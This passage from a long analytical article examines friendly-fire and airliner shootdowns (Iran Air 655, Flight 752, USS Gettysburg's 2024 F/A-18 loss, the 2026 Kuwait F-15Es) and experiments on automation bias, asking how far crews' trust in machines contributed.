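Critics have asked why another ship judged the aircraft correctly. Newspapers reported at the time that two frigates had seen the airliner level or climbing, and the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* named them as *Sides* and USS *Elmer Montgomery*. Fogarty found that *Montgomery* never picked the aircraft up on radar, so only *Sides* is a valid comparison. Her captain, Commander David Carlson, thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. Some of his crew had worked out that it was an airliner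 and were shouting about it. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's account, Carlson also concluded that it was an airliner but did not pass this on.

He had an easier decision than Rogers because the aircraft was flying past his ship, and he told Fogarty's inquiry only that it posed no threat to *Sides*. His reasons were that the aircraft was not emitting radar signals, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and that Iran had no record of using them that way. But *Sides* was about 18 miles from *Vincennes* and on the same data link, so those reasons would have applied almost as well aboard *Vincennes*.

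The most damaging criticism is that *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. Fogarty's full report records this, but American officials did not acknowledge it publicly until the early 1990s. The ship's location weakens the claim that Iran had brought an airliner into an American ship's path, though it has no bearing on why the crew misjudged the aircraft.

### Flight 752 and a radar facing the wrong way

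At about 2 am on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran's Revolutionary Guards expected a counterattack. They put their air defences on the highest alert and stationed mobile missile units around Tehran, some near the international airport. The authorities left the airspace over the city open. Nine airliners took off before Flight 752, eight of them after Iran launched its missiles.

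Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner. Iran's accident investigators eventually blamed a misaligned radar and an operator's error, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). They treated the military's conduct as outside their remit. The most detailed outside review, Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), drew on public sources and classified intelligence. Its team of Canadian officials had no access to the operator or to the recorders in his vehicle, and bulldozers were at work on the crash site within hours.

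The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-built vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles and needs a crew of three or four. Iran's investigators wrote that the crew moved it 100 metres at 4.54 am, and that its direction readings were 105 degrees out afterwards. An airliner climbing out of the airport to the south-east therefore appeared on the operator's screen in the south-west, the direction of Iraq. According to Binnie (2020), a journalist at the defence publisher Janes, the investigators' July 2020 report had put the error at 107 degrees, which would have had the same effect.

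Flight 752 left at 6.12 am with permission from civilian and military controllers. By Iran's timings, the operator identified it as a threat at 6.13.56. At 6.14.19 he tried to report it to a coordination centre, which was supposed to help him identify targets and approve any launch. The message is not in the centre's recordings. He got no reply and fired at 6.14.39. The missile exploded near the aircraft seventeen seconds later, and thirteen seconds after that he fired again. The airliner burned and crashed at 6.18.

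General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's investigators recorded 43 seconds between detection and launch, 20 of them after the failed call. That was little time, but enough to try the centre again. The second launch is harder to excuse as haste, since the operator apparently fired after checking that the first missile had not destroyed the target. *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* (Iran International) reports the investigators' view that the second missile probably did no damage. The Canadian team thought it had exploded but could not tell what damage it did.

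The misalignment explains why an airliner seemed to come from Iraq, but not why it looked like a cruise missile. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the error would have rotated the whole picture without changing the height or speed of anything on it. The aircraft was climbing, so the display may have held evidence against the operator's conclusion, much as the consoles on *Vincennes* did. The team did not know how clearly this Tor displayed altitude. If the climb was clear, the operator relied on a wrong bearing despite contrary evidence, which is automation bias as defined earlier. If he saw only an icon approaching from the enemy's direction, the term fits much less well.

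His other means of checking may have been poor. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian military IFF sets can use a different radio band from civilian transponders, so the two may not have been able to communicate. The Tor can also carry a television camera, which might have shown the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark. Nobody outside Iran knows whether this vehicle had an IFF set or a camera, or whether the crew used them.

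The launch itself broke the rules. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) listed a decision to fire without authorisation among the causes Iran's investigators had identified by that July. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict this. They thought commanders had probably delegated authority to fire further down the ranks than usual that night, but were very unlikely to have given it to a single operator.

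In the April 2003 Patriot launch, software fired under a standing permission when the officer in charge meant only to get ready. The operator near Tehran, by contrast, fired without permission. The rules required him to hold fire if he heard nothing from his commanders, but he treated their silence as permission to shoot. If Iran's account is true, the operator exceeded what his commanders had authorised, and the system carried out his command.

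### What Canada disputed

The Canadian team found no evidence of a premeditated attack and accepted that the operator had probably made an honest mistake, but they objected to Iran's attempt to treat that mistake as the full explanation.

They doubted that moving a vehicle 100 metres under its own power would upset its alignment, since such systems do not normally need recalibrating after so short a move. They thought a loss of direction was more likely after transport by trailer with the power off, though they could not show this had happened. They also doubted Iran's claim that the Tor then stayed on standby until 6.07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off, because a crew on the highest alert and expecting American missiles was unlikely to leave its radar idle for more than an hour.

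Four other airliners left the airport between 4.54 and Flight 752's departure. If the radar was on, each of them should also have appeared to come from Iraq, and the operator should have asked his commanders about them. The team concluded that those commanders very likely missed several chances to notice that his picture did not match theirs.

The argument depends on rejecting the standby claim. The team's own experts conceded that with the radar off, there would have been much less chance to spot the error. The team relied partly on classified material, so outsiders cannot check whether its confidence is justified. Its account also doesn't explain why the operator, if he saw four airliners in the wrong place and held fire each time, fired on the fifth. The most likely reason is the lost contact with the centre. Perhaps his commanders had told him what the earlier aircraft were, and this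 time nobody answered. In that case, the link to the centre had been making up for a faulty radar for an hour without anyone realising.

Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or a clogged network had cut the operator off. The Canadian team found no sign of jamming and thought it more likely that traffic had overloaded the network or the staff. They pointed out that a general failure should have affected other missile units too, but Iran had reported no such trouble.

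The team's strongest criticism concerned decisions made hours earlier. Iran's military had rated the risk of mistaking an airliner leaving Tehran for an enemy as low. It kept the airspace open, warned no airlines, and relied on one precaution, requiring military approval for each departure. A military centre approved Flight 752, but Iran has never explained whether anyone told the missile unit under its flight path.

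The Prime Minister of Canada said the review confirmed his government's view that Iran had broken international law.

### What the courts have decided

In May 2021, in a case brought by victims' relatives, the Ontario judge Edward Belobaba ruled that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism. He later awarded the families of six victims 107 million Canadian dollars. A month after his first ruling, however, the Canadian team reported that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. The team's view of the operator's intent is better supported. Iran did not defend the lawsuit, so the judge heard only one side, and he needed only to find intent more likely than not.

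In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the Tor unit to 13 years in prison and nine others to shorter terms. The court held that the commander had fired without permission and against orders. The ruling matches Iran's official account but does not independently support it, because the same state ran the air defences, the investigation and the trial. Victims' relatives dismissed the proceedings as a way to protect senior officers.

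Another Ontario court ruled in June 2024 that Ukraine International Airlines had been negligent in letting the flight leave. This seems to conflict with the Canadian team's view that Iran had put too much blame on the airline, which had received no official warning. Both may be right, because an airline can have a duty to find out about a danger that a government has hidden.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023 and to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization in January 2024. In March 2025 the council rejected Iran's objection that the council lacked jurisdiction. That ruling did not determine how the Tor came to fire.

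### Whether more automation would have helped

Fogarty remarked that Rogers might have held fire if he had used only Aegis's data. That supports making better use of the system's measurements, but not letting it make the decision. As Crowe stressed, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. If the ship had been in automatic mode, and its criteria had included the standing order to treat anything from Iran as an assumed enemy, it might have fired at 20 miles, when Rogers chose to wait.

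Modest automation would have helped. Fogarty recommended that the Navy make the IFF set follow the selected aircraft and consider putting altitude on the large screens. Crowe wanted the screens to indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The first change would have removed the likely source of the F-14 report, and the others would have let Rogers see for himself that the airliner was climbing.

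Near Tehran, software that compared the Tor's radar picture with civilian radar could have exposed the misalignment as soon as an airliner appeared in the wrong part of the sky. Fully automatic firing might have made things worse, because it would have used the same misaligned bearings and skipped the call for approval.

The Patriot shootdowns show why none of this supports a general rule of trusting the machine.

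| Incident | What the machine had | Likely result if people had relied on it more |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Correct height, speed and IFF reply | Rogers might have held fire |
| Flight 752 | Wrong direction, but probably correct height and speed | Depends on which reading the operator relied on |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | A false label, "anti-radiation missile" | The same shot |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A false ballistic missile track | The same launch, perhaps sooner |

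Checking the display again would have helped the crew of *Vincennes*, but not the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003. On *Vincennes*, a second look at the altitude readout would have shown that the aircraft was still climbing. The Patriot display was wrong, and the crew would have seen the same false symbol for as long as the jet kept descending towards them. The US Army had trained its Patriot crews largely to believe their displays, which is the lesson a navy would draw from *Vincennes* alone, but crews cannot tell in advance which kind of error they will face.

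## Friendly jets shot down over the Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at jets from its own strike group over the Red Sea. One destroyed an F/A-18F, whose two airmen ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. *Gettysburg* was an Aegis cruiser like *Vincennes*, but it also had data links meant to show its crew where every friendly aircraft was. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation almost a year later.

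### Two missiles in forty seconds

The carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* had entered the Red Sea on 14 December to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. *Gettysburg* was responsible for the strike group's air and missile defence but did not arrive until 18 December, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

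On the evening of 21 December, *Truman*'s jets carried out the group's first strike on Houthi targets. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. *Gettysburg*'s commander, Captain Justin Hodges, told investigators that this had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

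In *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructed the timing from the Navy's report. By 21.51 GMT, shortly before 1 a.m. in Yemen, the strike aircraft were back on the carrier. Some defensive patrols, refuelling jets and an E-2D radar plane were still flying, but the watch on *Gettysburg* believed every friendly aircraft had landed.

At 23.23 the cruiser detected two approaching tracks. Hodges and two of his officers dealt with them. About a minute later, the crew radioed that they were engaging one of the tracks, and fired. Their target was a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft. It was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The airmen saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them.

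About forty seconds later, *Gettysburg* fired at the next jet, five nautical miles behind the first. Its crew had seen the first jet explode and called mayday. The pilot lit the afterburners, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Nobody had warned the crew of a helicopter approaching to land on the cruiser, and the flash of the first launch overwhelmed their night-vision goggles.

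US Central Command's first public account left most of this out. It mentioned only one jet and said the jet had just taken off from the carrier (Fortune, 2024), when it had been about to land.

### Why the jets had no friendly label

Several systems could have shown the watch that the two tracks were friendly jets. All of them had problems that night.

| System | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
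|---|---|---|
| IFF Mode 5, an encrypted military mode | A coded reply marking the jet as friendly | It failed about eleven times a day in the previous week and five times in the last five hours. Replies were out of date, missing from the display or not matched to shared tracks |
| Link 16, a data link between ships and aircraft | Each jet's own report of its identity and position | It went down for about three hours that evening, and there was a separate problem with these reports |
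| Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft | One shared track for each aircraft | IFF replies did not attach to the shared tracks |
| The cruiser's own radar | A continuous record of each jet's flight | The crew reduced its coverage so that the helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing |
| The E-2D radar plane | A second view from above | Its radar was faulty |

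The reduced radar coverage could have made matters worse, because jets that had been in the air for hours might have appeared on the cruiser's screens as new contacts at close range, much as a low-flying missile would. This is an inference from the timing, since the public accounts don't describe what the operators saw when full coverage returned.

The two jets ended up with the label "unknown" instead of "friendly". The meaning of that label depends on how well the IFF equipment is working. Suppose an approaching track is equally likely to be a jet or a missile before anyone looks at the IFF display, and let *q* be the chance that a friendly jet shows no friendly mark. A missile never shows one, so the chance that an unmarked track is a missile is 1 ÷ (1 + *q*). If the equipment fails to mark one friendly jet in 100, an unmarked track is a missile 99% of the time. If it fails to mark every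 second jet, the figure falls to 67%, and a crew that fires at every unmarked track fires at its own side one time in three. These rates are illustrative. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the crew can tell them apart only by knowing whether the equipment is working.

The watch on duty did not know that IFF had failed, according to The War Zone. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working. But several sailors told investigators about frequent IFF trouble, and Shukla took the figure of eleven failures a day from the watch officer's logbook. Somebody had reset the system five times that evening. Each reset may have looked like a repair, which would explain how the crew could know that IFF kept failing and still believe it was working at 23.23.

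The crew also did not tell the strike group about the five failures, although the group's standing orders required every American ship to have working IFF. Officers on the carrier therefore had no reason to treat the cruiser's identifications with extra care.

### Who could have stopped the shots

The carrier's approach controllers had been in contact with the first jet, so somebody in the strike group knew what it was. At 23.25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that had been taken for a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop.

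The group worked by "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. When *Gettysburg*'s crew announced that they were engaging a track, others could object, but the crew did not need an answer before firing. Patriot's automatic mode has the same default, with software in place of a ship's captain.

Shukla argues that this arrangement suits a force whose sensors and links all work, and that the known faults called for tighter control. But a ship under missile attack may not have time to ask permission. The Silkworm that Iraq fired in 1991 flew at 605 knots, or about ten nautical miles a minute. Requiring a voice check with the carrier whenever IFF had recently failed would have been a workable compromise, because asking "Do you have anyone on approach?" takes only a few seconds.

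Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

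The finding about time reflects worse on some of these people than on others. Before the first launch, somebody on the carrier had about a minute to connect a radio report about a track with a jet in the landing pattern. The admiral had about forty seconds between the launches, and the first missile was still in flight for part of that time. The five minutes without a ceasefire order are much harder to excuse. Both missiles had been launched by then, but the third aircraft was still at risk.

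### Training, fatigue and the captain's responsibility

*Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The ships' joint training before the deployment had included a two-day group sail. One official told investigators that this was too short to find out what didn't work and try something else.

Planning for the strike made the separation worse. An officer on the carrier controlled the defensive fighters, while *Gettysburg* controlled the missiles, so each needed to know the other's plan. Members of the air wing could not remember anyone from the cruiser's air defence team attending the rehearsal. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the zones where jets and missiles would both be operating. Because the crew never had the full plan, their mistaken belief that everyone had landed is easier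 to understand.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reported only that fatigue may have played a role. Task & Purpose quotes a similarly cautious reference to "physiological and psychological factors". Investigators made a firmer finding of fatigue in a different accident on the same deployment, in which *Truman* lost another jet when a badly assembled arresting cable failed.

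Investigators mostly blamed Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk of the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

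Their standard was "the totality of information available" to the captain, which includes things he could have known but didn't. That is stricter than asking whether the shot made sense given what he believed. A captain who thinks that all his own aircraft have landed, that his IFF works and that missiles are still coming has a fairly strong case for firing at an unidentified contact. The stricter standard is reasonable because knowing the state of his ship's equipment was part of the captain's job. It would have been unfair to the Patriot crew of March 2003, who could not have known about their software's record.

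### How much the machine contributed

People appear to have made the decision to fire both shots. Investigators assessed Hodges's decision to engage, and the crew announced the first engagement by radio. This evidence fits Aegis's approval mode much better than its automatic mode, Auto-Special.

An equipment malfunction contributed to the shootdown by leaving Aegis without IFF data. If IFF had worked, both jets would probably have been labelled friendly and Hodges would have had no reason to fire. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected Aegis "across the board", on other ships as well as cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies.

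The fault alone was not sufficient to cause a shootdown. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting in the region, and if the fault was as widespread as officials said, many of them must have had it, but *Gettysburg* is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet. Luck may account for some of the difference. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted an American Reaper drone, and Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

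Trust in the equipment explains much of the rest. Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This meets the definition of automation bias more clearly than either of the 2003 Patriot cases, because the crew's log contained a long record of recent failures. But the bias was unusual in that the system seems to have given no identification, and the crew treated the lack of a friendly symbol as evidence of a threat.

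The public accounts do not establish how the classification changed from "unknown" to "cruise missile". If Aegis suggested the change, the case is closer to the Tornado shootdown. It seems more likely that people made it, probably based on the evening's attacks and their belief that no friendly aircraft were still in the air. That belief came from a human error in keeping track of aircraft, not from an IFF fault.

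Some evidence also suggested that the jets were not missiles. The first was flying at half the speed of the 1991 Silkworm. The second was at 5,000 feet, whereas most anti-ship cruise missiles fly low to avoid radar. Neither fact was conclusive, since some cruise missiles are slower than a Silkworm, but together they were a reason to call the carrier.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's summary, attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis, so anyone who read only the summary would take this for a human failure. More automation would have been dangerous that night, though such a reader might conclude that it was the remedy. If the crew had put Aegis in Auto-Special with firing rules that covered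 unidentified tracks like these, it could also have fired on the third aircraft, which the crew did not fire on.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 am on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighter-bombers went down over Kuwait. All six airmen ejected and survived. In its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" that had fired by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

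Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* pointed out that the statement had not specified which kind of weapon fired. Many people took "air defenses" to mean ground-based missile batteries, such as the Patriot systems Kuwait operates, but a country's air defences can also include fighters.

The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. An unnamed US official told the Journal that one pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets, according to EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also reported, from its own unnamed sources, that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible. Central Command declined to comment because the investigation was open.

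The two reports may share sources, but limited physical evidence also supports them. In an article on the newspaper's story, The War Zone judged that the damage to one of the jets was consistent with an air-to-air missile. According to Defense Mirror's *USAF F-15s Shooting*, an amateur video appears to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 attacking at very close range with Sidewinders, which are short-range air-to-air missiles. The survival of all six airmen also fits a Sidewinder somewhat better than a Patriot, because the Sidewinder's warhead is much smaller than that of the older Patriot missiles.

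Officially, Kuwaiti forces shot down the three F-15Es by mistake. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, attributed three of the four F-15E losses in the campaign to friendly fire. As of late September, public information had not fully explained why the jets were misidentified. A fighter's missiles most likely brought them down, but that conclusion rests on unnamed officials and outside analysis.

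### The case for blaming automation

Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presented it as a warning about automated weapons and linked it to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The article mentioned the Wall Street Journal's report but said the consensus pointed to a Patriot missile. It also conceded that the public might never learn whether software, people or both were to blame.

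No published evidence shows that a Patriot battery fired at the F-15Es, let alone in automatic mode, and the reports about the F/A-18 count against it. If a fighter pilot fired, he chose to launch each missile himself. Patriot had shot down two friendly jets in the same region in 2003, and Iranian missiles gave crews a reason to use automatic mode, but this shows only that a Patriot error was plausible.

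Automation might still have contributed indirectly. Fighter pilots often rely on a ground controller or a data link to identify hostile aircraft. If a faulty radar track or a failed IFF check had caused the jets to be labelled hostile, the pilot could have acted on incorrect information from a machine, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. Or he might have seen three jets during an Iranian attack and misidentified them by eye, without relying on a computer. The public record does not show which happened.

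Some commentators suggested that the Kuwaiti pilot had attacked deliberately. Defense Mirror drew that conclusion from the close range and what looked like a dogfight. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), The War Zone considered it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, but also found it hard to believe that this pilot had turned on an ally.

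The three shots were probably not separate judgements, which weakens the argument from three mistakes. A pilot who had decided that a formation was Iranian would assume that every jet in it was Iranian. The pilot also had a reason to expect Iranian aircraft. In the same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers, and the day before, an Iranian drone had killed six Americans at a base in Kuwait.

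Close range doesn't rule out an honest mistake either. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq to identify them by eye, then shot them down, killing 26 people. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that a US F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 after what Central Command, in a preliminary assessment, called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

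The most useful evidence about the Kuwait losses would be the recordings from the F/A-18 and its controllers. They could show whether anyone told the pilot the jets were hostile, whether he sent an IFF challenge, and what answer appeared on his display.

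## Experiments on when people follow a machine's wrong advice

Experimenters can test how a machine's advice affects decisions by giving it to one group and withholding it from another. After a real shootdown, nobody can test what the same crew would have done without the advice. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran such an experiment in the late 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Their 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, reported the first direct comparison of the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

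### Eighty students and a fallible computer

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes the set-up. Eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this half that the computer sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct.

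Of the 100 events, the computer gave no instruction for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events for which it gave no instruction, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The students with the computer also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

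Yet the students with the computer did better overall. The table gives average correct responses. The unaided score in the third row is calculated by subtracting the other rows from the total.

| What the computer did | Events | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
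| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The computer gained its users about eleven correct responses and lost them about six, so it helped overall unless a mistake on the last twelve events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake. In air defence it can be, because obeying one false alarm can kill a pilot.

The students guessed that the computer was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They obeyed it even though they underrated it, so blind faith doesn't explain these results very well. Those who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more of both kinds of error. Skitka compared this to the way people make less effort when they share a job with a teammate.

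Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated airline flights in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Other researchers varied the level of automation and found that 75% of crews shut down an engine when their equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's state, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

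Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to remember seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. A crew may therefore sincerely tell accident investigators that they checked a track when they did not.

### Why people check a good machine less

In a 2016 review of this research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more errors with automation that was consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

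Checking a machine's advice takes attention away from other tasks. Let *c* be the harm from that lost attention, *p* the chance that the machine is wrong, and *L* the loss if nobody notices. A check is worth making only if *pL* is greater than *c*. If the machine improves from one error in ten to one in a thousand, the expected benefit of each check falls to a hundredth of what it was. People learn that checking has become less useful without calculating it, because their checks rarely find anything. They also get less practice at recognising a failure.

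Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 engagements and its crew misses 30% of them, so 30 get through. A better system makes only 50 errors, but its crew is less attentive and misses 80%, so 40 get through. If a system makes only one error, at most one can get through, however inattentive the crew. Better automation is therefore more dangerous when crews' attention falls faster than the machine's error rate. The greatest risk probably comes from a machine that is reliable enough for people to stop checking it closely but still fails fairly often.

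Lyell and Coiera compared steady with varying accuracy, so the steadiness of a machine's accuracy may matter as well as its average. Seeing a machine fail now and then reminds people to check it. Trainers can provide that reminder by inserting false tracks into exercises, without making the weapon itself less reliable.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to air defence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds. In each test round they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

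In most rounds, people gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice was labelled as coming from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described the adviser either as having had extensive testing and training or as still undergoing them. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the label.

People changed 23% of their answers. Since random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, they probably switched in a little under half of the disagreements. They changed slightly more answers in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Describing an AI adviser as well tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Skill mattered more, as people who got every practice round wrong changed over 25% of their answers after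 AI advice, compared with 18% among those who got every practice round right.

For the best-known result, Horowitz and Kahn scored each person on an index combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People at the bottom changed 20% of their answers after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this account, novices distrust AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and experts know where it fails.

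The fall at high index scores is less certain than the rise. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for novices. About three-quarters of the sample scored below 0.32, so the upper end of the curve is based on few people.

Half the advice was right, so changing an answer did not necessarily mean trusting the advice too much. The share of changes that corrected a mistake is better evidence that expertise helps. Among people who had done badly when practising, that share was about 50% for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad. But nobody assigned people to learn about AI, and those who had may differ in other ways, such as education or patience with puzzles.

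### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, offering a little course credit, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

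| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

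Elsewhere the paper gives lower rates of changing answers, 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, without explaining how the basis differs. On either basis, the cadets changed their answers less often.

The figures for wrong advice come only from the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. The fourth row is more informative than the third because people can't follow wrong advice in rounds where the advice is right. Its figures are also adjusted for differences in practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. In both rows, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

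The cadets also responded to how the experimenters described the adviser. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It might be in a real unit, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were relying on an uninformative label.

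It is still unclear whether military training protects people from automation bias. The cadets had taken courses on technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them about AI, which could well explain the gap. But West Point selects its students and nobody tested them before they arrived, so the gap may have existed already. In the adjusted comparison, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education made the difference. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that identifying an aircraft from its shape doesn't depend on the year, but willingness to take an AI's advice could easily have changed in three years.

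Even if the training does protect cadets, it is a university education for future officers, very different from the drills the Patriot crews of 2003 had done.

### When nobody can check the answer

People deferred to the machine much more often when the evidence disappeared before they decided. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer, and then chose whether to fire a simulated missile.

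| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Making it look or behave more like a person had little effect. Participants who changed their first answer had been less confident in it (about 50% on average) than those who kept theirs (about 66%).

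Deferring to the robot may have been reasonable, since someone who is half sure and thinks an adviser is better at the task should change their answer. Participants in the online experiment did rate the robot as better than themselves. But no participants in either situation were told whether they or the robot had been right, and their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was competent. The crew that fired on the RAF Tornado was in much the same position.

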